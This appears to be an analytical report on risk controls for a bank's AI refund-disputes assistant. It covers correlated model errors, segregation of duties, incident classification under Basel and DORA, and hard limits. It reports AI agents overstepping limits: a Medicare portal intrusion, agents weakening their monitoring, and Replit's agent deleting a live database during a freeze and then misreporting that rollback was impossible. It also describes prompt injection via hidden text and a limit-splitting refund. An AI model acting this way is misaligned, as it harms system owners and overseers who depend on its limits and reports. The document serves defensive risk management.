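Engineers once hoped to make software safer by having several teams write their own versions of the same program and combining the programs' outputs by vote. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently. Working from one specification, students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides whether a simple anti-missile system should launch an interceptor. The students had instructions not to discuss the work, and each program had to pass 200 random tests.

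Knight and Leveson then ran every program on a million further tests. Six programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But on 1,255 tests, at least two programs failed together. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, this would have happened on only about 126 tests. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

Some of the shared faults came from the same gap in understanding. A program can check whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring the angle between them, which is 0 or 180 degrees if they do. More than one student forgot the 180-degree case. Programs from both universities had faults in common, so having different teachers and classmates did not prevent shared faults.

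Knight and Leveson's experiment used one small problem. They concluded that voting may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that it is useless. Their results also suggest that two human clerks are less independent than banks tend to assume.

### Do language models make the same mistakes?

Developers train language models on much of the same public text, often with similar methods. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against the 33% expected from random choices among the three wrong options. On a second set of questions, with 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, against an expected 13%.

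Models from the same company agreed more often. Errors also matched more when both models were more accurate, even if they came from different companies. Mistakes in the answer key could explain some of this, because two good models would both be marked wrong for the same correct answer. Such mistakes are unlikely to explain all of it, since the pattern also appeared when 20 models rated job applicants' CVs.

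A test on legal questions comes closer to the assistant's job of applying written rules. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the vote often went against it.

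Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimates how much a panel of models is really worth. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, and a standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

```
effective votes = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2
```

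The panel of nine models was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member was right 71.8% of the time. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. When all nine models agreed, they were still wrong on 9% of the items. The right answer was defined as the majority view of 100 people, so some of these errors may be differences of opinion. But people's errors overlapped less than the models' did on the same measure.

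Adding more models can't help with questions that all of them get wrong. In Chen's *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), 67 models from 21 providers all failed the same 17 of 330 maths problems, or 5.2%. The correlations between pairs of models predicted only about 2%. Seventeen is a small number, but a bank that estimated a large panel's reliability from pairwise correlations would probably overestimate it.

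A paper by Gorbett and Shaham, of the US bank Capital One, and Jana suggests that buying the checker from a different vendor makes little difference. They had 15 open models judge whether claims were true, and read the verdicts from the models' internal activity as well as from their text. In one version of the internal test, the correlation between errors was 0.36 for models of the same family and 0.26 for models of different families, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%.

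The benefit was small partly because the test was hard. The internal readings were wrong about a fifth of the time, so even independent errors would often have coincided. If the same correlations held for models that are wrong on one dispute in 200, switching to a model from a different family would cut the bank's shared errors from about 360 to 260 a year. That reduction seems worthwhile, but correlations measured on general-knowledge questions may not hold for disputes.

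Gorbett and colleagues also offer a way to find some shared errors without an answer key. They ask each model whether 61 is larger than 72 and, separately, whether it is smaller. A model that says yes to both must be wrong about one of them, and if two models do this, they share an error. The bank could ask about a refund, "Is this within policy?" and "Is this outside policy?" After correcting for the models' tendency to answer yes, the method found between 30% and 78% of the errors that pairs of models shared in their written answers. It can't find the others, where both models consistently give the wrong answer.

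### Do models favour their own work?

A checker might also overrate text that it or a similar model wrote. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested models from four older open families as judges, each choosing between pairs of answers. Each judge's support for its own family's answers was 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points higher than the other judges' support for the same answers. No judge saw its own answers. The judges were also unreliable, because swapping the order of the two answers changed the winner in 55% of pairs.

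A model that gets a question wrong is often poor at judging anyone's answer to it, which explains much of what earlier studies described as favouritism towards its own answers. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, replaced each judge's own wrong answer with a wrong answer from another model and asked the judge to choose again. The judges often preferred that wrong answer too. On average, their difficulty with these questions accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that earlier methods had measured.

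A checker is weakest on the disputes it would have got wrong itself, so a copy of the assistant's own model is a poor choice for the bank. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 models on nine sets of problems and found that checking helped most when the checker came from a different model family. The better a model was at solving the problems, the more likely it was to accept wrong answers from itself or other models in its family. In Epoch AI's November tests, models also preferred their own output to better human work.

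### When a second model does help

A second model can catch many errors, even though models share some. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, gave 116 programming problems to Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. One model wrote a program, and a reviewer could then rewrite it without running it.

| Writer | No review | Reviewed by Claude | Reviewed by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
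| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

Claude's review greatly improved GPT-5.5's programs, but they were still slightly worse than Claude's own unreviewed programs. The gain therefore probably came from using a better programmer, not just a different one. GPT-5.5 also improved its own work by 12.9 points, so a model can catch some of its own mistakes.

When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's programs, it fixed three and broke 13. This is a good reason to let a checker hold a refund but not change the decision. If the checker holds a refund by mistake, staff can release it, and the customer loses only a little time.

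In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 programs, tutorials and scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had written. Two reviews by the same Claude model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by another company's model found 56.7%. Two reviews by the strongest outside model, GPT-5.4, did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so Song can't tell whether the gain came from using different models or from the outside model's ability. Some records of Claude's reviews are also incomplete. A cheap outside model did no better than Claude reviewing its own work, and starting the review in a fresh session made no significant difference.

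The best choice among models is a capable checker from another vendor, but even the pair from different vendors missed more than 40% of the planted errors. A newer model from the same vendor can also catch what an older one missed, as when Opus 4.7 found the Claude Code fault that Opus 4.6 had not.

To measure how well a checker works, the bank should collect a few hundred of its own disputes that the assistant decided wrongly and count how many the checker objects to. It should also count how often the checker objects to correct decisions. The checker's overall accuracy isn't enough, because a checker could be right on 99.5% of disputes and still fail on the ones the assistant gets wrong.

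Suppose the checker catches 60% of the wrong decisions and objects to 2% of the correct ones. In a year it would raise 600 justified objections and about 4,000 unjustified ones. Staff could review them all in about 380 hours, at five minutes each. The bank would prevent up to 600 of its 1,000 errors, which makes the checker useful even though it is far from independent.

### One agent with three jobs

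The assistant assesses a dispute, approves a small refund, and writes the record of what it did. A bank would normally give these jobs to three people. If one clerk did all three, that clerk could invent a dispute, pay the refund, and file a convincing explanation. The assistant has no use for the money, but an error in its assessment also affects the refund and the record. If it misreads the date of a hotel cancellation, it pays the refund and then records the wrong date as the reason, so an auditor who reads only the record will find nothing wrong.

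The bank can divide the work by giving each job a separate account on the bank's systems (its identity) and its own set of permissions (its entitlements).

| Job | What the account may do | What it may not do |
|---|---|---|
| Assess the dispute | Read the message and payment record; propose a refund | Release money |
| Approve the refund | Read the proposal and the original records; release or hold the payment | Create or change a proposal |
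| Write the record | Copy every input, decision and payment into the log | Change or delete an entry |

Ordinary software can do the third job, because copying requires no judgement. The record then contains the customer's message as well as the assistant's interpretation of it.

This division limits the damage if something takes control of one account. If a customer hides instructions in a message and the assessing agent follows them, the agent can propose a bad refund but can't pay it. The division fails if the bank lets every agent log in with the same employee's account, which also makes it impossible to tell from the log who did what.

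Giving the assessing and approving agents separate accounts divides their powers but doesn't make their judgements independent. If both run on the same weights, they may misread the same cancellation policy or follow the same hidden instruction, and a single vendor update can change both at once. It helps if the approving agent decides from the original records before it sees the proposal, so that the first agent's argument can't influence it, though it may still make the same mistake on its own. For small refunds, the approver may not need to be a model, since an ordinary program can check the amount and the date.

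The assistant also shouldn't be able to change its own controls. If its account has no permission to change the monitoring software, it can't weaken its monitoring the way OpenAI's agents did.

### Who can change the model's instructions?

Staff who can edit a system prompt have more power than most approvers. A dishonest employee at the bank could add a line telling the assistant to accept any claim that quotes a certain reference number, and give the number to friends. A hundred claims of $50 would cost the bank $5,000. Each refund would be within the assistant's limit, and the log would list the assistant as the approver.

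A review process for prompt changes can fail, as it did with Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. In the early hours of 14 May 2025, Grok began telling users of the social network X about "white genocide" in South Africa, even when they had asked about something else, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt, made at about 3:15 that morning, which directed it to give a specific response on a political topic. In a statement quoted by VentureBeat, the company admitted that somebody had circumvented its review process, but it did not say who had done so or how.

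xAI reversed the change, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). It promised further checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, and a team to monitor Grok's answers. It also began publishing Grok's prompts so that outsiders could examine every change.

An employee had already made such an edit in February, telling Grok to ignore sources claiming that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. According to Fortune (2025), xAI's chief engineer said that the employee had made the change "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". Users found the line because they could already see the prompt, and xAI removed it. The engineer took this as a sign that the system was working. But the system detected the change only after an employee had put it into use alone, and three months later somebody again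 put an edit into use alone.

Publishing prompts also has limits as a control. In July 2025, xAI blamed antisemitic posts by Grok on a set of instructions, and Willison noticed that one of those instructions was missing from the company's published prompt history. xAI was updating that history by hand, and Willison recommended updating it automatically whenever a new prompt went live.

The only public account of how the May edit happened is xAI's own, and it is short. But it describes an ordinary failure, in which the process included a second approval that the system did not enforce. Conventional segregation of duties can prevent this, because the parties are people. The bank can block every account from installing a prompt until a second person has approved that exact text. It should treat the right to edit the prompt as seriously as the right to release payments.

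### Is a person a better second check?

A human reviewer should be more independent of the assistant than another model would be, because the reviewer has a career to protect and did not learn from the same training data. But reviewers lose much of this independence if they see the assistant's answer first. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify old mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The suggestions were wrong for 12 of the 40 test images.

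| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

More experienced radiologists did better, but even the best group was wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. No patient's care depended on these readings, and radiologists may be more careful at work. But the bank's reviewers would have even less reason to be suspicious, because the assistant is right on 199 of every 200 disputes. A reviewer who approves everything without reading it will finish sooner and still be right 99.5% of the time.

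The bank can preserve a reviewer's independence by hiding the assistant's decision until the reviewer has made one. Doing this for all 550 disputes a day would take about 46 hours of work, or six full-time staff, and would leave little point in having the assistant. It is more practical for large refunds, for cases where the checking model flags the assistant's decision, and for the random sample that staff already decide blind.

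Where reviewers do see the assistant's decision, the bank can test them by planting wrong refunds among the real ones, then removing the planted ones before any money moves. If a reviewer catches 16 out of 20, the true catch rate is probably between 56% and 94%. That range is wide, but a test of this size would still reveal a reviewer who approves everything. The bank should also check how much time reviewers have. Someone who must approve 60 refunds an hour has one minute for each, which isn't enough if a proper check takes five.

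### Verdict: holds if adapted

Segregation of duties still works for dividing powers. Separate accounts can keep one agent from assessing, paying and recording a refund by itself, and a second person can approve changes to its prompt. The control needs adapting when one model checks another's judgement, because the bank can no longer assume that separate parties make independent mistakes. The bank has to measure how many of the first model's actual errors the checker catches, and set the checker's role accordingly. A second check can be worthwhile without full independence, but if the bank can't measure how much the models' errors overlap, it should treat agreement between them as little better than one model's judgement.

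There is strong evidence that models share errors, drawn from hundreds of models and several kinds of task, though mostly from questions with known answers rather than payment decisions. The evidence that a different vendor's model makes a better checker is mixed, because few experiments separate the effect of using a different model from the effect of using a more capable one. There is good evidence from medicine that people defer to machines, but the bank would have to measure how much its own reviewers do so.

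## When does a model's wrong output count as an incident?

Suppose the disputes assistant tells a customer that the bank refunds cancelled hotel bookings up to a week after the stay. The bank has no such rule, and six days later an employee rejects the customer's claim. The customer complains, and someone has to decide whether to log an incident and, if so, its type and severity.

The decision to count a wrong output as an incident guides the response and any report to a supervisor, and it also goes into the bank's records. Managers later search old incidents for patterns. The operational risk team adds up the losses of each type, which can affect how much capital the bank needs. Under the Basel framework, published by the Bank for International Settlements, a bank must hold more capital if its losses over ten years are high for its size. The European Banking Authority's *Final Report on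 the Mandates in the Operational Risk Loss Group* (2025) explains that the EU has switched off this link to capital. Larger EU banks must still collect the loss data.

One classification can't easily serve all these uses. Someone on duty at night has minutes to decide whether to wake an engineer, but the final loss may take months to calculate. Managers can learn a lot from a near miss, but it never enters the loss data because it causes no financial loss.

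### Seven types of loss and a test for major incidents

Basel sorts operational losses into seven event types. The definitions below follow an older legal text, *Loss event type classification* (2011), and standard Basel usage.

| Event type | What it covers | Example at the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Internal fraud | Acts of a type intended to defraud or to get round the law or company policy, involving an insider | A clerk refunds a friend |
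| External fraud | Acts of a type intended to defraud or get round the law, by an outsider | A customer disputes a genuine purchase |
| Employment practices and workplace safety | Breaches of employment or safety law; discrimination | A clerk wins a claim for unfair dismissal |
| Clients, products and business practices | Unintentional or negligent failures towards clients; flawed products | Staff mislead customers about their right to a refund |
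| Damage to physical assets | Disasters and other external events | A flood wrecks the disputes office |
| Business disruption and system failures | Breakdowns of systems | The payment system goes down |
| Execution, delivery and process management | Processing errors; trouble with suppliers | A clerk refunds the wrong account |

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... supplementing Regulation (EU) No 575/2013* (2026) keeps these types and divides them into 26 narrower categories. Each loss belongs in exactly one category, and there is no category for "other". The regulation took effect on 23 September as Regulation 2026/1167, according to Regulation Tomorrow (2026).

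DORA has a separate test for incidents that a financial firm must report. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024) sets the thresholds.

| Criterion | Any of these meets the threshold |
|---|---|
| Clients and transactions | Over 10% of the service's clients; over 100,000 clients; over 30% of financial counterparties; over 10% of the daily average number or value of transactions; any client or counterparty whose trouble would affect the firm's objectives or the market |
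| Reputation | Media coverage; repeated complaints from different clients; likely failure to meet regulatory requirements; a material loss of clients |
| Duration and downtime | An incident lasting over 24 hours; over 2 hours of downtime in systems that support critical or important functions |
| Geography | An impact in two or more member states |
| Data | Damage to data that harms the firm's objectives or compliance; a malicious intrusion that may lead to data losses |
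| Cost | Over €100,000 |

An incident is major if it affects critical services and meets two of these thresholds. A successful malicious intrusion that may lead to data losses is enough by itself.

DORA also requires a firm to treat small recurring incidents as one major incident if they happened at least twice within six months, have the same apparent root cause, and together pass the test for a major incident. Firms must check for this every month, although the rule exempts the smallest firms. The rule looks well suited to a model that keeps making the same mistake, but it depends on knowing the cause, and investigators often can't find one for a learned model.

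### Five events at the disputes desk

Most things that can go wrong with the assistant fit one of Basel's types, but often they fit two.

| Event | Nearest type | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant invents a refund rule for one customer | Clients, products and business practices | It also looks like a processing error |
| Its accuracy slowly declines | Execution, delivery and process management | It has no clear start |
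| A vendor update shifts its decisions | Execution, delivery and process management | Only the vendor may know the date |
| It exceeds its authority | Execution, or internal fraud | The answer may depend on intent |
| Hidden text in a customer's document misdirects it | External fraud | The model's weakness can vanish from the record |

In the EU, the type that staff choose for the invented rule determines which labels they must add. If they choose clients, products and business practices, the European Commission's *Annex to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (2026) requires the label "Legal Risk – Misconduct". If they choose the category for using a model, which belongs to execution, they must add "Model Risk" and may not add the misconduct label. Only the category for flaws in a model's methodology gets both labels. Two banks could therefore record the same invented rule so differently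 that a supervisor would not connect the records.

Severity is harder to judge than type here, because one customer's loss is small but the assistant may have told 200 others the same invented rule. Staff should search the stored replies for that rule before grading the incident.

When a model declines slowly, it is hard to say when the incident began. Under DORA, a firm measures an incident's duration from when it occurred, or from when the firm detected it if the start is unknown. If the firm later finds an earlier start in its logs, it uses that date. This works for a vendor update if the vendor discloses when it made the change, but less well when a new kind of dispute gradually becomes common, because no log entry marks the start. The EU's labels handle the vendor's part well, since a loss involving a technology supplier gets both "ICT risk" and "Third party risk".

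Suppose the assistant has a $50 limit on refunds, so it refunds $90 as two payments of $45. If a clerk did this, the bank would suspect a deliberate attempt to get round the limit. The Federal Reserve's *Detailed loss event type classification* (2003) lists "unauthorised activity" under internal fraud and gives three examples of it. It describes unreported transactions and misstated trading positions as "intentional", but not the third example, an unauthorised type of transaction that loses money.

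The definition of internal fraud covers acts "of a type intended to" defraud or get round the rules. That could mean the act only has to be of a kind people use for that purpose, so the split refund would qualify whether or not a model can have intentions. But the definition also requires an internal party, and it is doubtful that software is one. Execution, delivery and process management seems the better category, with a separate note that the assistant got round a limit. Without the note, the most worrying fact about the event would be easy to miss, because the category also includes typing errors.

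Intent is easier to establish in the last event. A customer uploads a hotel receipt containing an instruction to approve the claim, written in white text on a white background, and the assistant pays $45. This technique is called prompt injection. External fraud fits this event well because someone set out to deceive the bank, although Deloitte's *CTRL + Operational Risk* argues that prompt injection doesn't fit naturally into established top-level categories. However, the EU annex bars the "Model Risk" label for every kind of external fraud, so a bank that searches its losses for that label won't find this one.

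Under DORA, a firm could reasonably classify the same receipt as a $45 fraud, because the customer never logged in to anything and the assistant already had permission to read documents and issue refunds. But if the hidden text made the assistant reveal another customer's records, the firm might have to classify it as malicious, unauthorised access, and that alone could make the incident major.

### Two thousand wrong decisions and no downtime

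Slow decline is the most serious problem for classification because it can do the most damage before anyone logs it. Shelby compares it to "grey failure", engineers' term for a component of a large network that is neither fully working nor fully broken. Grey failures are a known nuisance in networks, and Shelby expects them to be normal for AI.

Suppose the assistant's error rate rises from 0.5% to 1.5%. Over 200,000 disputes a year, that adds 2,000 wrong decisions, or five to six a day. None of them causes downtime, so none would count toward a limit on outages.

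DORA's other thresholds do better.

| Threshold | When the extra errors would meet it |
|---|---|
| Over 2 hours of downtime | Never |
| Over 24 hours' duration | On the second day |
| Over 10% of the service's clients | Never, as they affect about 1% |
| Over 10% of the daily average number of transactions | After about ten days, when they reach 55 |
| Over €100,000 in costs | Not from refunds alone within a year |

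If handling disputes counts as a critical service, a literal reading of the test would make this a major incident after ten days. So Shelby's criticism of time-based limits applies less to DORA than to a firm that watches only for outages. Even in the UK, as Shelby describes it, an impact tolerance can limit the extent of a disruption as well as its length, so a bank may already be able to set one measured in wrong decisions.

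But the ten-day figure depends on how the bank defines the service. If it counts all card payments, say a million a day, the transactions threshold rises to 100,000 errors, which would take 50 years to reach. The literal reading would also give the bank a major incident about every three weeks while everything was running as planned, because the assistant's ordinary error rate of one in 200 produces 55 wrong decisions in that time. The same would be true of a team of clerks with that error rate. The thresholds are useful only after someone has distinguished incidents from normal operation.

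DORA defines an incident as an unplanned event, or a series of linked events, that compromises the security of a firm's systems and harms its data or services. A learned model that misreads more disputes than it used to has harmed the service but arguably hasn't compromised the security of any system, so the definition doesn't settle whether its errors count as an incident.

Because DORA counts staff costs towards the cost threshold, a bank that investigated errors thoroughly could have a more expensive incident than one that didn't. If all 2,000 errors were undeserved refunds of the maximum $50, they would cost the bank $100,000 in a year. Finding them could cost more, since reviewing three months of disputes at five minutes each takes about 4,200 hours, or €125,000 at an assumed €30 an hour.

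Wrongly refusing a refund saves the bank money, so these errors add nothing to the cost of the incident or to the loss data unless customers complain and get compensation. The EU's figure for annual losses also leaves out any loss below €20,000, or below €100,000 in some cases. A thousand undeserved refunds of $45 each exceed the lower limit only if the bank records them as a single $45,000 event.

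The bank can solve much of this by opening an incident when errors exceed a preset rate. Shelby proposes the same principle, asking firms to decide beforehand "how bad is too bad" and to switch to a fallback when wrong answers exceed that tolerance. Shelby expects monitoring to be harder when a firm rents its model, but the bank's monthly sample works no matter who runs the model.

In that sample of 600 disputes, the assistant's normal rate would produce about three errors and the higher rate about nine. If the bank opens an incident at seven errors, it gets a false alarm about once in 30 months and has roughly an 80% chance each month of catching the rise. The higher rate would add about 170 wrong decisions a month. Once the incident is open, the bank can use the sample to estimate its size. Nine errors suggest about 250 wrong decisions that month, though the true number could be anywhere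 from 115 to 475. DORA tells firms to estimate when they can't determine the number of clients or transactions affected.

### The agent in the Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent got into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026) reports that the agent was doing a health research task. Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026) reports that it accessed both public and non-public files. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) gives the fullest timeline, drawing on press reports and OpenAI's own account. The agent made the server run instructions sent through a public reporting interface, without needing a password, and reached four government systems in all.

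OpenAI didn't notice the access until mid-August, while reviewing old training and evaluation activity after a different incident. It told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the access, in a five-paragraph email to a public inbox. OpenAI says it had meant to finish investigating before giving the agencies a detailed account, and now accepts that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

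The government was also slow to recognise what it had received. Staff read the email the next day but took until 15 September to tell the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cybersecurity agency, and until 22 September to ask OpenAI for details. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) describes emails and texts showing delays and worries in Canberra.

DORA's reporting process deals with this problem by letting firms report before they know everything. According to the rules for its report templates, published on EUR-Lex, a firm can update earlier information in later reports and reclassify a major incident as non-major. If OpenAI had followed a similar process, it could have sent a short warning in August and corrected it in September. That would have saved at most about 26 of the 84 days, because OpenAI didn't know there was anything to report for the first eight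 weeks.

Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). These judgements are consistent because the first concerns the harm, while the second concerns what the agent did and how OpenAI handled it. An agent that breaks into a server and finds nothing of value has caused little damage, but the same behaviour on another server could be disastrous.

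Most schemes classify incidents only by the harm they cause. DORA makes an exception only for malicious intrusions. If the portal had been a bank's public statistics page, it would probably not have supported any critical function. The incident would then probably not have been major unless the intrusion was malicious, in which case the service would have counted as critical and the incident could have been major immediately. An agent trying to finish a research task isn't obviously malicious, but the server's owner would want as fast a response as for a malicious intrusion.

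By 16 October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune. OpenAI groups these cases by behaviour, whereas an ordinary loss register would include only those that cost somebody money. The cases show that a developer can keep such a record, but not how often agents misbehave, because the count omits cases OpenAI didn't find or publish and doesn't include the number of tasks the agents completed.

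A bank could give every incident two grades and escalate it according to the higher one.

| Event | Harm | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 extra wrong decisions in a year | High | Ordinary: the assistant stayed within its permissions |
| One invented refund rule | Low, if no other customer received it | Ordinary |
| A $90 claim split into two refunds | Low | Serious: the assistant got round a limit |
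| A $20 refund issued through a clerk's account | Low | Serious: the assistant used access it wasn't given |

A short list of triggers would help keep the grading of behaviour from flooding managers with trivial cases. The triggers would be getting round a limit, using somebody else's access, reading data the task didn't need, altering logs or monitoring, and giving a false account of any of these. The bank can observe nearly all of them in its logs without deciding what the model intended. A wrong answer by itself is not a trigger, because the harm grade and the error rate already cover it.

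### Legal definitions of an AI incident

Definitions from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) reflect this distinction. Since 2024, the OECD has defined an AI incident as an event, or series of events, in which an AI system leads directly or indirectly to harm. The harm can be to people's health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to such an incident. The split refund is therefore at least a hazard, even if the customer deserved the $90. These definitions have no legal force and don't specify whom a bank should contact.

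The EU's AI Act covers much less. Providers of high-risk systems must report a serious incident, which means a death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. They normally have up to 15 days to report it after becoming aware of it. Discrimination by a credit model against one group of applicants could qualify. The disputes assistant probably isn't a high-risk system, so its provider wouldn't have to report even 2,000 wrong decisions under the Act.

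Shelby reports that a provisional agreement in May 2026 postponed the main obligations for high-risk uses such as credit scoring to December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products to August 2028. The agreement still needed formal adoption in July. DORA already applies, so it matters more to an EU bank for now.

### A new category or a flag?

One remedy would be to add an eighth event type for AI. This would give invented rules and split refunds an obvious place and let managers easily see the total. But it would also group a fraud, a processing error and a case of discrimination together just because a model was involved in all three. ORX, an association through which banks and insurers share loss data, explains that event types are used to answer the question "What happened to trigger this operational risk loss?" Whether a model was involved is a separate fact about the loss.

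A new type would also make new data inconsistent with the historical record. Because the EU left its seven types unchanged, it can ask banks for comparable data going back to 2016. An eighth type would start with no data, and some losses that used to count as fraud or processing errors would move into it. A fall in recorded fraud might then reflect only a change in how staff classified losses.

The alternative is a flag, an extra label that staff can add to a loss of any type. ORX (2022) planned a climate flag so that members could begin to share climate-related losses. Deloitte describes an "AI/ML" flag in ORX's reference taxonomy that works the same way, and reports that most banks are fitting AI into their existing categories. The OCC likewise tells its examiners not to treat AI as a separate risk category.

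It is less clear how much the AI flag will reveal about losses across the industry. ORX's *Event Type Operational Risk Reference Taxonomy* (2019), based on the taxonomies of 60 firms, gained guidance on AI and machine learning in 2023. For shared loss data, however, ORX names flags for climate, cyber, resilience and third-party risk. According to ORX's *Agora*, which describes its new platform for exchanging this data, the flags go on large losses. A thousand wrong refunds of $45 each would probably get no flag unless a bank had combined them.

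Some evidence suggests that flags help. ORX's *The power of a common language* reports that, in the first round of data on the new platform, many important risks, such as third-party risk, seem to become visible only when firms use the narrower categories and the flags. ORX calls the data partial, and it has an interest in promoting its own taxonomy. Flags are also easy to add later. ORX's *EBA finalises new operational risk event taxonomy* (2025) reports that the EBA added one for cyber risk to its final version. Experts quoted in *New EBA taxonomy could help integrate emerging op risks* expect the EU's flags to let banks track AI too.

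A flag is useful only if staff can apply it to any type of loss. The EBA describes its flags as independent of the event type, but the annex limits "Model Risk" to three of the 26 categories, so staff can't apply it to the hidden-text fraud. A bank can avoid this problem by using an unrestricted flag in its own records and translating it into the EBA's terms when it reports to supervisors.

An "AI involved" label will also become less informative as banks use AI more widely. If the assistant handles every dispute, every loss from a dispute gets the label, including those where the assistant was right and a clerk overruled it. The bank would learn more by recording the model version and what went wrong: a false statement, a wrong decision, an action beyond the model's authority, or following an outsider's instructions. Staff could choose among these in seconds, and an investigator could later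 count them.

A flag is better than a category, mainly because it keeps the old data comparable and still lets staff record a fraud as fraud. But neither would have helped anyone notice the slow decline, since staff can label only what they have logged.

### Verdict: holds if adapted

Incident classification still works for most of what the assistant can do wrong. Basel's types fit the five events reasonably well, and DORA already lets firms estimate numbers, combine recurring incidents and count harm that occurs without an outage. The bank needs to add a trigger based on the error rate, because without one a decline in the assistant's performance may never be classed as an incident. It also needs to grade behaviour as well as harm, and to add a flag that staff can attach to any incident type.

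The evidence on where existing rules fall short is strong because it comes from the wording of the rules, though supervisors might read some of them less literally. The Medicare case is good evidence that an event can do little harm and still need a fast response, but it is one case, and much of the account comes from OpenAI. Shelby's argument about silent degradation rests on reasoning and a hypothetical example, but real cases support it, such as the outdated threshold at the London breast-screening sites. There is hardly any evidence yet on whether flags or behaviour grades help banks catch more AI failures.

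## Which controls work whatever the component is?

A payment system that rejects any refund above $50 is enough to stop the assistant from refunding $5,000. Whoever wrote that check didn't have to predict what the assistant would do, because the check depends only on the amount. By contrast, the bank has to measure the assistant's error rate if it wants to open an incident when that rate rises.

Banks have many controls of this kind, most of them older than language models.

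| Control | At the bank | Why the four properties leave it intact | How it can still fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least privilege (no more access than the job needs) | The assistant's account can read disputes but not change customers' addresses | The access system rejects a forbidden request on every run, about any kind of dispute, from any version of the model | The account has more access than anyone realised |
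| Transaction and rate limits | $50 a refund, $5,000 a day | The payment system adds up money and ignores the reasons for a refund | The limit applies to each payment, and the assistant splits a claim |
| Separate test and production (live) environments | Engineers try new prompts on copies of old disputes | Nothing a model does in the test system reaches a customer | Someone leaves a password for the live system in the test system |
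| Tamper-resistant logs | Separate software records every request, and the assistant can't edit the record | The software copies each request, whatever the model writes about it | An action bypasses the logging software |
| Backups | A daily copy of the disputes, under a separate account | The copy already exists when the model fails, whatever the cause | The account that deletes the data can also delete the copy |
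| Suspension | Staff disable the assistant's payment account | The model doesn't have to cooperate | Nobody on duty has the authority to do it |
| Fallback | Staff decide disputes without the assistant | The work no longer involves the model | The bank has too few staff, or they are out of practice |

These controls still depend on sound software and careful settings. Emergent behaviour can include bypassing a limit, as when OpenAI's agent got into the Medicare portal without a password. A new scam can also fool the staff who take over from the assistant.

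The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, recommends most of these controls. In one example, a malicious insider asks an agent that installs security patches to apply a patch and also "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both, because its account can write almost anywhere, including to logs the insider had no right to delete. The agencies therefore want agents to have no write access to logs and no power to change their own privileges. They also warn against checking permissions only when an agent starts up, since an old approval may no longer be valid.

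The agencies go further and advise firms to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. A $50 refund may be low-risk, but payment records are sensitive, so the disputes assistant would be hard to reconcile with that advice.

### A code freeze that didn't stop the agent

The bank could also put its limit in the system prompt: "Never refund more than $50." But the model may not follow the prompt every time. Suppose 40,000 disputes a year involve more than $50, and the assistant obeys the instruction in 99.9% of them. It would still break the limit about 40 times a year, and the prompt wouldn't cap the size of those refunds. A vendor update could also change the 99.9% overnight. If the payment system enforces the limit, no refund above $50 gets through as long as the code is right. The instruction is still useful for getting the assistant to send large claims to staff instead of promising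 customers money that the payment system won't release.

Replit's agent builds software from requests in plain language. In July 2025, it deleted a live database while Jason Lemkin, the founder of a community for software businesses, was trying out the agent. According to Fortune (2025), the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. A "code and action freeze" was in force, and the agent had instructions not to proceed without human approval. The freeze, whatever it consisted of, had not removed the agent's ability to write to the live database.

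The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback wouldn't work. This was wrong, and Lemkin recovered the data manually. He later told Fortune that he should have challenged the agent's answer.

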